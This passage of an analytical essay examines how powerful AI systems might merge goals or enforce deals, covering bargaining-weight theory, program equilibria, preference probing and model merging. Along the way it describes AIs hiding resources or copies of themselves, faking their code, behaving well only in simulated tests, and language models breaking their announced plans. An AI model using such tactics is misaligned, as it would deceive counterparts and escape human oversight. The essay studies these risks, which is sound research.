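w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights. E₁ is an expectation calculated with the first party's beliefs, and E₂ is one calculated with the second's.

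Now suppose the successor will make an observation o before it acts. The first party's expected utility is the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability it gives to each one multiplied by the utility it expects in that case. The successor's action after one observation doesn't affect what it can achieve after a different one, so it can deal with each case separately. After seeing o, it should choose the action that maximises

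w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Each party's weight is now its original weight times the probability that party gave to what the successor saw. If both parties gave it the same probability, the ratio of their weights stays the same, as it does with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A assigns an event a probability of 0.9 while B assigns it 0.5. If the event happens, each weight is multiplied by the probability that system gave it, which yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B. Scaling these to add up to one gives A a weight of about 0.64 and B about 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weights become about 0.17 and 0.83. A loses more weight when it is wrong than it gains when it is right because it was so confident.

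With logarithmic utilities and 100 tonnes of steel, A would get 64 tonnes in the first case and 17 in the second. A and B each expect about 60 tonnes on average, based on their own beliefs. They can't both be right, but both prefer this contract to a fixed half each.

The shifts build up over time. If A and B disagree in the same way about ten unrelated events and all ten happen, A's weight rises from 0.5 to more than 0.99. A party that assigned zero probability to an event that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

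Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move would fail with probability 0.2. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, a sequence the second party had given a probability of only about 0.17. When moves could fail, the agent's first move failed, which the first party had ruled out. That party's weight fell to zero at once, and the agent went to goal 2.

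The researchers also ran 100 simulations from each position to calculate how much reward the second party, which lost, would expect at each step. Its expected reward fell sharply only once the agent turned. A party in that position might want to withdraw from the deal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that such bets could make contracts and treaties more attractive, provided the parties are still willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. The loser could still withdraw from a treaty, but not from a merger in which it had already handed everything to a joint successor.

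### Averaging beliefs

Dai had instead suggested in 2008 that the successor average the parties' beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, Dai's successor would give A and B's event a probability of 0.7. After seeing whether the event happened, it would still weight both parties' goals equally. In the cake example, a robot built this way would treat red and green as equally likely and cut the cake in half. Alice and Bob would both prefer the bet to that contract.

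However, economists have found a good reason to average both beliefs and utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to fight a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to being killed. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. A successor built on Critch's rule would hold the duel. One that averaged their beliefs would give each man an even chance of winning, calculate an expected utility of −2 for each, and call it off.

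Earlier economists had shown that a society that must follow every unanimous preference generally can't combine its members' beliefs and utilities into a single belief and a single utility function unless one member dictates. Gilboa and colleagues thought this requirement was too strong. The gentlemen agree only because their opposite goals and contradictory beliefs happen to cancel out, and society has no reason to endorse a choice that must rest on someone's mistake. Gilboa and colleagues therefore required society to follow unanimous preferences only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They proved that society must then use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utility functions, which is Dai's formula.

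The right choice therefore depends on whose point of view matters. An outside observer who has to act for both gentlemen has good reason to use the average. But A and B will decide whether to sign a contract based on their own beliefs, and by those beliefs Critch's version can be better for both. His result therefore better predicts what self-interested AIs would agree to.

The effect might still be small. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own. Two AIs that had pooled all their evidence before merging might disagree about little. If B knows something that A doesn't, A might accept a lower bargaining weight in exchange for the information instead of betting against B.

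When a reader raised Critch's result with Dai in 2019, Dai replied that AIs that can merge will use decision procedures that remain the same kind after a merger. He thought his own proposal, updateless decision theory, might already be one. An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best by its starting beliefs and carries it out without revising them. Critch's derivation fixes the weights from that starting point, and the shift appears only when someone recalculates them after an observation. Dai said he hadn't thought about this much, and he set aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Even if he is right, the difference may lie more in how we describe the agent than in what it does. An updateless robot that had adopted Alice and Bob's plan would still give Alice the whole cake if the cake looked red.

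### From vetoes to a single goal

Two AIs could also avoid choosing weights by keeping their separate goals and letting each veto any joint decision. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the researcher John Wentworth argued that such a committee can be stable, even though no single utility function describes its choices. It accepts a change only if no member objects, so nobody can lead it in circles and take its money, as could happen to the travelling agent in Omohundro's example. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, whose traders will never unanimously vote to redistribute their own wealth.

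Four years later, he changed his mind after a colleague pointed out that the members could sign contracts with each other. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues for his new view with the example of two friends, John and David, who are sharing a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They get a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap.

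John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so their vetoes can block an improvement they would both like. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that each will allow the swap he would otherwise veto.

The two concessions have to change the same number of pizzas on average. Suppose that over a hundred evenings John's concession would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. David would lose more anchovy pizzas than he gained. They can fix this by tossing a coin when they sign to decide whether David's concession applies. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas then become pepperoni and the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. After signing, the committee has a complete ranking of the toppings and behaves like a single agent with one utility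 function.

The same kind of contract works whenever the committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. If no three options fit this pattern, the committee already acts as though it had a single utility function, and its members would gain nothing from the contract. A treaty that gives several AIs vetoes could therefore be a step towards a merger, because its members would keep finding improvements that the vetoes block.

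The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists several ways it could fail. John and David might expect different offers, so there may be no odds that suit both, though they could perhaps add a bet to the contract. The example also treats them as short-sighted when they veto swaps but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Far-sighted members would sometimes accept a worse pizza in the hope of trading it for a better one, and the value of each pizza would change as they learned what other people were offering. The contract would then have to be a policy for responding to new information, because a fixed ranking would go out of date. The members could also fail to agree on a contract, since many might improve on the vetoes.

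They might not need to change their preferences if they could agree in advance on a complete plan for every series of offers. But if they can't improve that plan in a way both would accept, it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, for the same geometric reason as in Critch's derivation. The committee would still look much like a single agent to an outsider.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AIs incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being switched off. Wentworth and his co-author argued that an AI with such preferences would have a reason to complete them, and concluded that the proposal won't work unless someone finds a way around this problem.

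Their argument also requires the members to keep their promises. Once John has allowed the swap to anchovy, David has the pizza he likes best, so he will want to break his promise and veto a later swap to pepperoni.

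## How could each side verify the deal?

A court can enforce a contract between two people. Two AIs that together control most of the world's resources may have no court above them, so each needs its own way to make sure the other can't cheat.

Vladimir Slepnev, who has discussed merging AIs in online forums, splits every conflict into bargaining and enforcement. The parties must first choose an outcome on the Pareto frontier (bargaining), then bring it about without anyone cheating (enforcement). He considers bargaining the hard part, because nobody has found a generally accepted fair rule for it and because there is no clear line between hard bargaining and extortion. Once the parties have agreed on terms, he expects enforcement to be easy enough for AIs.

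### Building a successor in four steps

Slepnev proposed a procedure for enforcing a merger:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the successor pursues their combined goals.

Slepnev suggests that the two AIs can arrange the process so that any deviation by one helps the other. Neither then has to prove that it is honest or rational.

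During the bargaining, a dishonest AI could bluff about its strength, or stall if it expects to be stronger next year. It could also propose a design with a flaw that only it has noticed, such as a definition of "staple" that would let the successor meet its obligations with staples a few atoms wide. The procedure assumes that each AI understands the design well enough to find such flaws, but not that either tells the truth, because nothing they say while bargaining is binding.

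Present-day language models suggest that neither side could safely rely on the other's word alone. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games in groups, for ten rounds each. Every model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 per cent of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan. Some models treated announcements as binding while others didn't, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round onwards.

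Even if both sides agree on every line of the successor's source code, one could cheat by tampering with the tools used to build it. A computer runs a translation of the source code into machine instructions, and whoever controls the translating program, or the factory that makes the chips, could add something that appears nowhere in the source. To guard against this, each AI could translate the code with its own tools and compare the results, and each could cut open a random sample of the chips. These checks are reliable only if both AIs can watch everything that matters and neither can fool the other's sensors.

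During the transfer, a party could attack halfway or hide some of its resources. For two evenly matched AIs, attacking becomes less attractive with every piece of hardware they hand over, as the earlier handover example showed. Hiding resources is harder to deter. Suppose A and B have 50 units each and agree on equal shares, but A conceals 10 units. If nobody finds them, the successor has 90 units and uses 45 for A's goal, which gets 55 in total with the hidden 10.

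The contract could therefore include a penalty. If the successor finds the hidden units, it takes them and moves 10 units from A's share to B's, so that A's goal gets only 40. If q is the probability of discovery, A can expect 55 − 15q units if it hides some and 50 if it is honest. Hiding benefits A only if q is below one third. If q is higher, A's cheating makes B better off on average, which is the kind of arrangement Slepnev had in mind. The penalty is part of the successor's goal, so it still applies after both original systems are gone.

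By the last step, neither AI should have much left to fight with, so it matters little if one switches off slightly later than the other. Either AI could still hide a copy of itself on a disk, to restart in a thousand years, and no inspection can rule this out. The procedure assumes that a copy with no factories or energy can do little harm to a successor that has nearly all of them.

A sceptic in one of these discussions argued that an AI able to prove its good faith could also fake the proof. The four steps largely avoid this problem, because they test a new machine and don't depend on what the originals are like inside. The sceptic also said that nearly every business deal he had seen involved some cheating, of a new kind each time. Slepnev replied that AIs could devise a very secure procedure themselves. This answer is weaker, because an AI clever enough to design such a procedure may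 also be clever enough to get round it.

### Cooperating by reading code

The two AIs might prefer to keep running and bind themselves by a treaty or by rewriting their own goals. Each would then need to know what the other will do. Unlike people, they could read each other's code to find out.

Game theorists have studied this possibility with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's first:

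| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Two rational players therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that each player submits a program, and a shared computer lets each program read the other before it chooses. He drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both players submit this program:

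*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that any outcome the players could reach in a game can be a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others did their best to limit its payoff. The programs carry out the plan if they all match, and punish any player who submitted a different program. This fits Slepnev's view that bargaining and enforcement are separate problems, because programs that read each other's code can enforce a wide range of deals without settling which one the parties should choose. Reading code doesn't guarantee a deal either. If B's program always defects, A can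 do no better than defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Checking for an identical program is also very fragile. Critch notes that both copies will defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two AIs from different developers would never pass such a test.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that decide based on what an opponent will do, regardless of how its code is written. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It can't just run the opponent's program, because two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

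Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to have a similar problem, since each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them got it wrong at first. Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is about formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic and the rules for reasoning from them. For any statement c, if a system can prove "if c has a proof, then c is true", it can also prove c.

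Let c be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument has five steps:

1. Imagine that c has a proof. From it we could derive a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and another that the second does.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other one and would therefore cooperate.
3. So c would be true. The formal system can work this out from the two programs, which means it can prove "if c has a proof, then c is true".
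4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove c.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The first three steps only imagine a proof. Löb's theorem supplies a real one using a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then c is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has one. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of c, and by step 3, c is then true. This shows that if L has a proof, c is true, which is L itself. We have therefore proved L, and c follows.

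As long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several alternatives, including a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

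A selfish player could do better than FairBot, which cooperates with a program that always cooperates even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates. An AI whose code showed that it would hand over its resources to anyone could expect PrudentBots to absorb it rather than merge with it.

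PrudentBot's second proof needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic contains no contradictions. When FairBot faces a program that always defects, it can't find a proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects. Contradictory axioms would prove anything, including that the program will cooperate, so PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot's search will fail.

Barasz and colleagues mostly worked with unlimited proof searches. Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k symbols and proved a version of Löb's theorem for such searches. Two FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough, but they defect if k is too small for them to complete any proof. Many pairs of differently written programs also cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and to search through longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

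Even when each side can see the other's real code, the result can be hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that some programs cooperate when you would expect them to defect, and listed ten open problems. One was what happens when FairBot meets a more trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect.

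*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved this for one formal system with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while the other program cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

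### Language models as players

Searching through every proof up to a given length is far too slow. A language model can instead read an opponent's code and judge what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. With comments and revealing class names removed, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84.2 per cent.

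They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. In each of ten rounds, both agents wrote a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played for ten turns. Before writing the next program, each agent could study the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times.

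Only the agents instructed to deceive often wrote feints, code designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They didn't score much better than their opponents, though the agents that had to play fair lost a moderate amount to the other two types. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first round, but the agents kept reacting to each other between rounds. Another language model classified only 9.9 per cent of the new strategies from the second round on as independent of the opponent's previous program.

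Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the simple payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the fair agents or the deceptive ones could take over, depending on the starting mix.

These results are fairly weak evidence for cooperation through reading code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents often settled on versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat can punish a defection on the next turn without reading any code, but Tennenholtz's players move only once. The experiment also guaranteed that the code each agent saw was the code its opponent ran.

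In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's. They used source code because an agent can't make sense of another's neural network parameters. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering game, but players in such games have much less reason to cheat than two rivals dividing up the world.

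### When the code is fake

In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer ensures that the program a player shows is the one that runs. Without that guarantee, B could show A a copy of FairBot but run a program that always defects, leaving A with 0 and B with 3. B could also show its real code and change it afterwards, which *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists among the problems with such commitments.

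Duclaux and colleagues proved that undetectable fakes remove the whole benefit of reading code. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. If neither player chooses programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those that were possible without showing any code, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

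An imperfect inspection can still help. If A recognises a fake with probability q and responds by defecting, B can expect 3 − 2q from faking and 2 from honesty, so A has to catch at least half of all fakes to remove B's incentive to fake. The temptation may be greater in a merger. In an earlier example, B had 60 units alone and would get 78 from an honest merger, while A and B together could produce 130. If B could get all 130 by deceiving A, but only 60 if A found out, A would have to catch about 74 per cent of fakes.

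Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight short, hand-written programs that had only partial information about which opponent they faced. In one version, the programs cooperated only if they calculated at least an 80 per cent chance that their opponent was one they were written to cooperate with. When their information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50 per cent instead of 80, cooperation required removing only 14 per cent of the uncertainty, and with a threshold of 100 per cent, it required full information.

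The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but the most cautious programs need to know nearly everything about each other. That is a problem for a merger, because an AI about to give up everything it has would presumably be very cautious.

A could also make a copy of B, run it in a simulated world and watch what it does. This fails if B can tell the simulation from reality, because B can then behave well in every test and differently in the real world.

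### When one side can't follow the code

If A is far more capable than B, B might not understand A's real code even if A shows it. In the experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, renaming everything in the code had a bigger effect on some weaker models. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, fell from 75.1 to 65.6 per cent even when it reasoned step by step, while o4-mini's fell only from 87.6 to 84.2 per cent. A superintelligence could presumably disguise its code far more effectively than by renaming things.

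The proof-based programs fail safely in this situation. If FairBot can't complete a proof, it defects, so a weak FairBot misses good deals but a stronger opponent can't trick it into a bad one. This protection depends on FairBot reading the code its opponent actually runs. An AI that relied on educated guesses, as language models do, wouldn't have this protection.

The stronger side can also help by supplying the proof, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In Duclaux and colleagues' project, Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, and a separate program checked every proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. Similarly, A could send B a proof that their joint successor will give B's goal its agreed share.

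B would still have to understand what A had proved. In the project by Duclaux and colleagues, people wrote the definitions and the statements of the theorems. If A wrote the definition of "B's agreed share", even a flawless proof might be useless to B. The proof would be about a mathematical description of the successor, so B would also have to check for itself that the machine matched it.

Some facts may have no short proof. Suppose a program will cooperate only because its search for a proof will fail. To predict this, B has to prove that the search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues showed that such a proof can be too long to fit within the search's length limit. How much longer than that limit it has to be is an open problem.

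### When there is nobody else to ask

The shared computer in the prisoner's dilemma is a kind of trusted third party. If there are many powerful AIs in the world, a third one, C, might fill this role by inspecting A and B to confirm that both have changed their goals. But C may have interests of its own. It might take a bribe, or approve a fake change by B because it would gain from A's defeat. *Conditional Recall* notes that mediators can act strategically too.

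If merging continues until only two groups are left, there is no longer even an unreliable C. Dai saw this difficulty with mutual modification, where each side has to know what the other is running after the change. A joint successor avoids much of it because the two sides only have to know about the new system, and both can watch it being built from the first component.

A and B could also replace the missing third party by building a neutral computer together, moving onto it, and letting it show each of them the other's real code. One critic of Slepnev objected that such a computer can't rule out cheating unless it controls all the relevant resources, so the two sides would practically have to merge before they could begin to negotiate. It might help if they first built a simple device that only counts chips or guards a single factory, then used it to monitor the construction of something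 larger. The weaker side would still have to be able to check each device.

To trust an existing AI, B has to know whether the code it sees is acceptable and whether that code is really running. Joint construction helps a lot with the second problem, the worry about faked code, but much less with the first. If the successor is a trained neural network, A and B could watch every step of its training and still not know what it would aim for.

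## Can neural networks combine their goals?

The paperclip agent has a formula for its goal, so another agent could read the formula, compare it with its own and average the two. Training adjusts all of a language model's billions of parameters together, and none of them is set aside to hold a goal. When Dai argued in 2019 that AIs will coordinate easily, a reader objected that a neural network might contain a utility function in a form that is hard to write down. Another reader called the assumption of explicit utility functions the biggest weakness in the argument. If nobody can find the goal, the parties can't put it into a contract or check that a successor has it.

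Dai gave three replies. First, AIs could isolate the parts of each network that encode its utility function, and the successor could maximise a weighted average of their outputs. Second, if those parts were too entangled with the rest, AIs with separable goals could merge and would therefore outcompete the others. Third, AIs with no utility function could still negotiate a successor whose values are a compromise.

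### Finding a goal inside a network

Researchers can partly measure what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", then fitted a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also trained linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a number from a network's internal activity, to predict the utilities. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

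In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a probe both to predict and to change a model's choices. They fitted probes to two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using choices between thousands of tasks. On new tasks, the probes' predictions had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 with the measured utilities. A probe corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. By pushing Gemma's activity in that direction while it processed one task and in the opposite direction while it processed the other, the researchers could move its chance of picking a given task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

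This looks a bit like the separable part Dai had in mind, but what it encodes depends on the character the model is playing. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, its probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing the usual order. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the characters. A rival that wanted to merge with Gemma would therefore have to decide which character's preferences to put in the contract. The preferences were also about which task to do next, which is much narrower than a goal for how the world's steel should be used.

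Other experiments cast doubt on whether today's models have stable goals to extract. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied details in the statements models compared and checked whether the models' preferences moved consistently in one direction. The models were substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured what seven models preferred, then gave them essays, translations and other tasks with either a preferred or a less preferred consequence attached. The preferred consequences did not reliably lead to better work. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions. The measured utilities therefore predict some choices, but they are a weak kind of goal if they don't affect how hard a model works.

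Reading a goal from the parameters alone may be harder still. For *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but the classifiers they then trained couldn't tell from the raw parameters which task a network had learned. The paper argues that goals aren't directly encoded in parameters, because very different parameters can serve the same goal. The networks were tiny and simple, and a probe has an easier job because it reads a network's activity while it runs. Still, none of these experiments moved a goal from one network to another, which is what Dai's first reply requires.

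Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. Two AIs with similar values would need to compromise less. But some shared preferences could still cause conflict. GPT-4o, for example, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and two systems that each put themselves first would be rivals.

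### Separable designs and negotiated values

Dai's second reply, that competition would favour AIs with separable goals, depends on how much productivity an AI loses by having them. In the earlier example, A and B could turn 100 units into 130 by merging. If separable goals made both AIs 10 per cent less productive, they would start with 90 units and end with 117, still more than the original 100. If they lost 25 per cent, they would end with 97.5 and would have done better with entangled goals and no merger. The first AI with a separable goal would also have no other such AI to merge with.

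There is little sign of this kind of selection yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that methods for explaining the networks have lagged behind their capabilities. Dai expected the pressure to come later, from AIs that redesign themselves. Such an AI might make its values explicit both to make deals and to protect those values from drift and manipulation. He thought this would be easier for AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, which he considered bad for safety.

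His third reply depends least on interpretability. Two AIs could each answer millions of questions about their preferences, bargain over the answers, and train a successor to give the answers they agreed on. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from the US census, collected its preferences, and retrained a model to match them. The model became less politically biased, including in scenarios it had not seen in training.

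This method replaces the problem of finding a goal with the problem of instilling one. Even if the successor gave the agreed answer to every question about factories on Earth, it could still do something neither party wanted when it reached an asteroid. Many different goals would produce the same answers about Earth, so the parties would have to trust that training had instilled the one they agreed on.

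### Averaging parameters

In the simplest form of what engineers call model merging, they take two networks with the same structure and average each parameter in one with the parameter in the same position in the other. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the full lists of parameters, the merged model is

θ = ½θ₁ + ½θ₂.

A common variation uses task vectors. Developers often start from a general model with parameters θ₀ and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular job. The task vector is the change that fine-tuning made, θ₁ − θ₀. Engineers can add several task vectors to the original model:

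θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)],

where λ controls the size of the change. Suppose one parameter was 2.0 in the original model, and fine-tuning changed it to 2.3 in a model for mathematics and 1.9 in a model for law. The changes are +0.3 and −0.1. If λ is 1, the merged parameter is 2.2. If λ is ½, it is 2.1, the same as the plain average.

Averaging two models usually works only if they come from the same ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a network computes the same thing if its internal units swap places and their connections move with them. Suppose a tiny network takes the number of paperclips and the number of staples and outputs the difference. Its first unit reads the paperclips, its second reads the staples, and the output adds the first and subtracts the second. A second network does the same job with the units in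 the opposite order. In the average of the two, each unit reads half the paperclips plus half the staples. The output parameters, +1 and −1 in one network and −1 and +1 in the other, average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input even though the two original networks always give the same answer.

A single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orderings, so two networks trained separately are very unlikely to match. Networks fine-tuned from the same ancestor mostly keep their units in the same places. They also stay close together, which limits the damage from averaging. If ℒ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model does its task, Song and Zheng give the bound

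ℒ(average) − ½[ℒ(θ₁) + ℒ(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8) × (distance between θ₁ and θ₂)²,

where L measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the models drift twice as far apart, averaging could do up to four times as much harm.

Engineers can partly get around the need for a common ancestor by trying to match up the units of two networks before averaging them. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) even averaged models of different sizes from the Qwen family by adapting their dimensions. Adding a small contribution from one model could pass on skills to another, but whether it did depended on the pair of models, the direction of the merger and the task. Two AIs from rival developers would probably have much less in common than two Qwen models.

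### What survives the average

Even models with a common ancestor can lose abilities. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a Google model with about a billion parameters. One learned to grade how harmful medical requests were on a four-point scale, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests even when someone had disguised them. The researchers then merged the copies in four ways, always giving them equal weight. The plain average and TIES, a method that keeps the largest changes and resolves conflicts between them, gave these results:

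| Model | Correct grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merged models still refused harmful requests but could no longer grade them. The task vector for refusal was four to five times as large as the one for grading in each layer of the network, so it dominated the result even though the two did not point in opposite directions. The effect is similar to the paperclip agent writing 10 log P instead of log P into the contract, except that here nobody chose to exaggerate.

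Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on fewer examples to make its changes smaller. Three of the four methods still graded at most 10.5 per cent of requests correctly. The fourth reached 20 per cent, but refused only 29.2 per cent of harmful requests. The experiment covered one small model and one pair of skills, and a different balance between the two might have worked better.

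Researchers disagree about how much merging endangers safety in general. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues as evidence that common methods can produce a highly misaligned model even when every original model was safe. Choudhary and colleagues say the same study shows that one misaligned model can compromise the aligned models it is merged with. The study's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, fits this weaker claim better.

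*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined a simpler case, averaging the parameters of instruction-trained models with those of the base models they came from. Scores on a toxic language test worsened towards those of the base models, while scores on a hazardous knowledge test stayed about the same. Safety training changes a model's parameters, as any training does, so averaging can dilute its effects.

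An engineer chooses the models and the value of λ, so these mergers are not agreements between agents. Neither model has any say in the merger or any alternative to protect. The coefficients are not bargaining weights, because they multiply parameters, and adding half of each model's parameter values doesn't produce half of each goal. The original models also still exist as files, so neither has given anything up. Most of these mergers combine branches of one model that a single developer controls, which makes them more like running several copies than like a deal between rivals.

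### Training one model on another's outputs

Two networks with no common ancestor can still learn from each other through distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains that developers use distillation to compress large models into smaller ones and to pass abilities from one generation of models to the next.

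Several developers now use distillation to combine specialists. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same process with twelve specialists. The student writes an answer, and at each step the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training then reduces the divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

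Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly.

Distillation can preserve skills much better than plain averaging. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) averaged six specialists, then distilled them into the result using questions that the specialists could answer but the averaged model could not. The final model kept 97.0 per cent of the specialists' average gain over the original model, compared with 79.8 per cent for the best earlier method. But the specialists all came from that original model, which made the averaging possible. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that a shared origin helps with distillation too, because models from the same base divide text into the same tokens.

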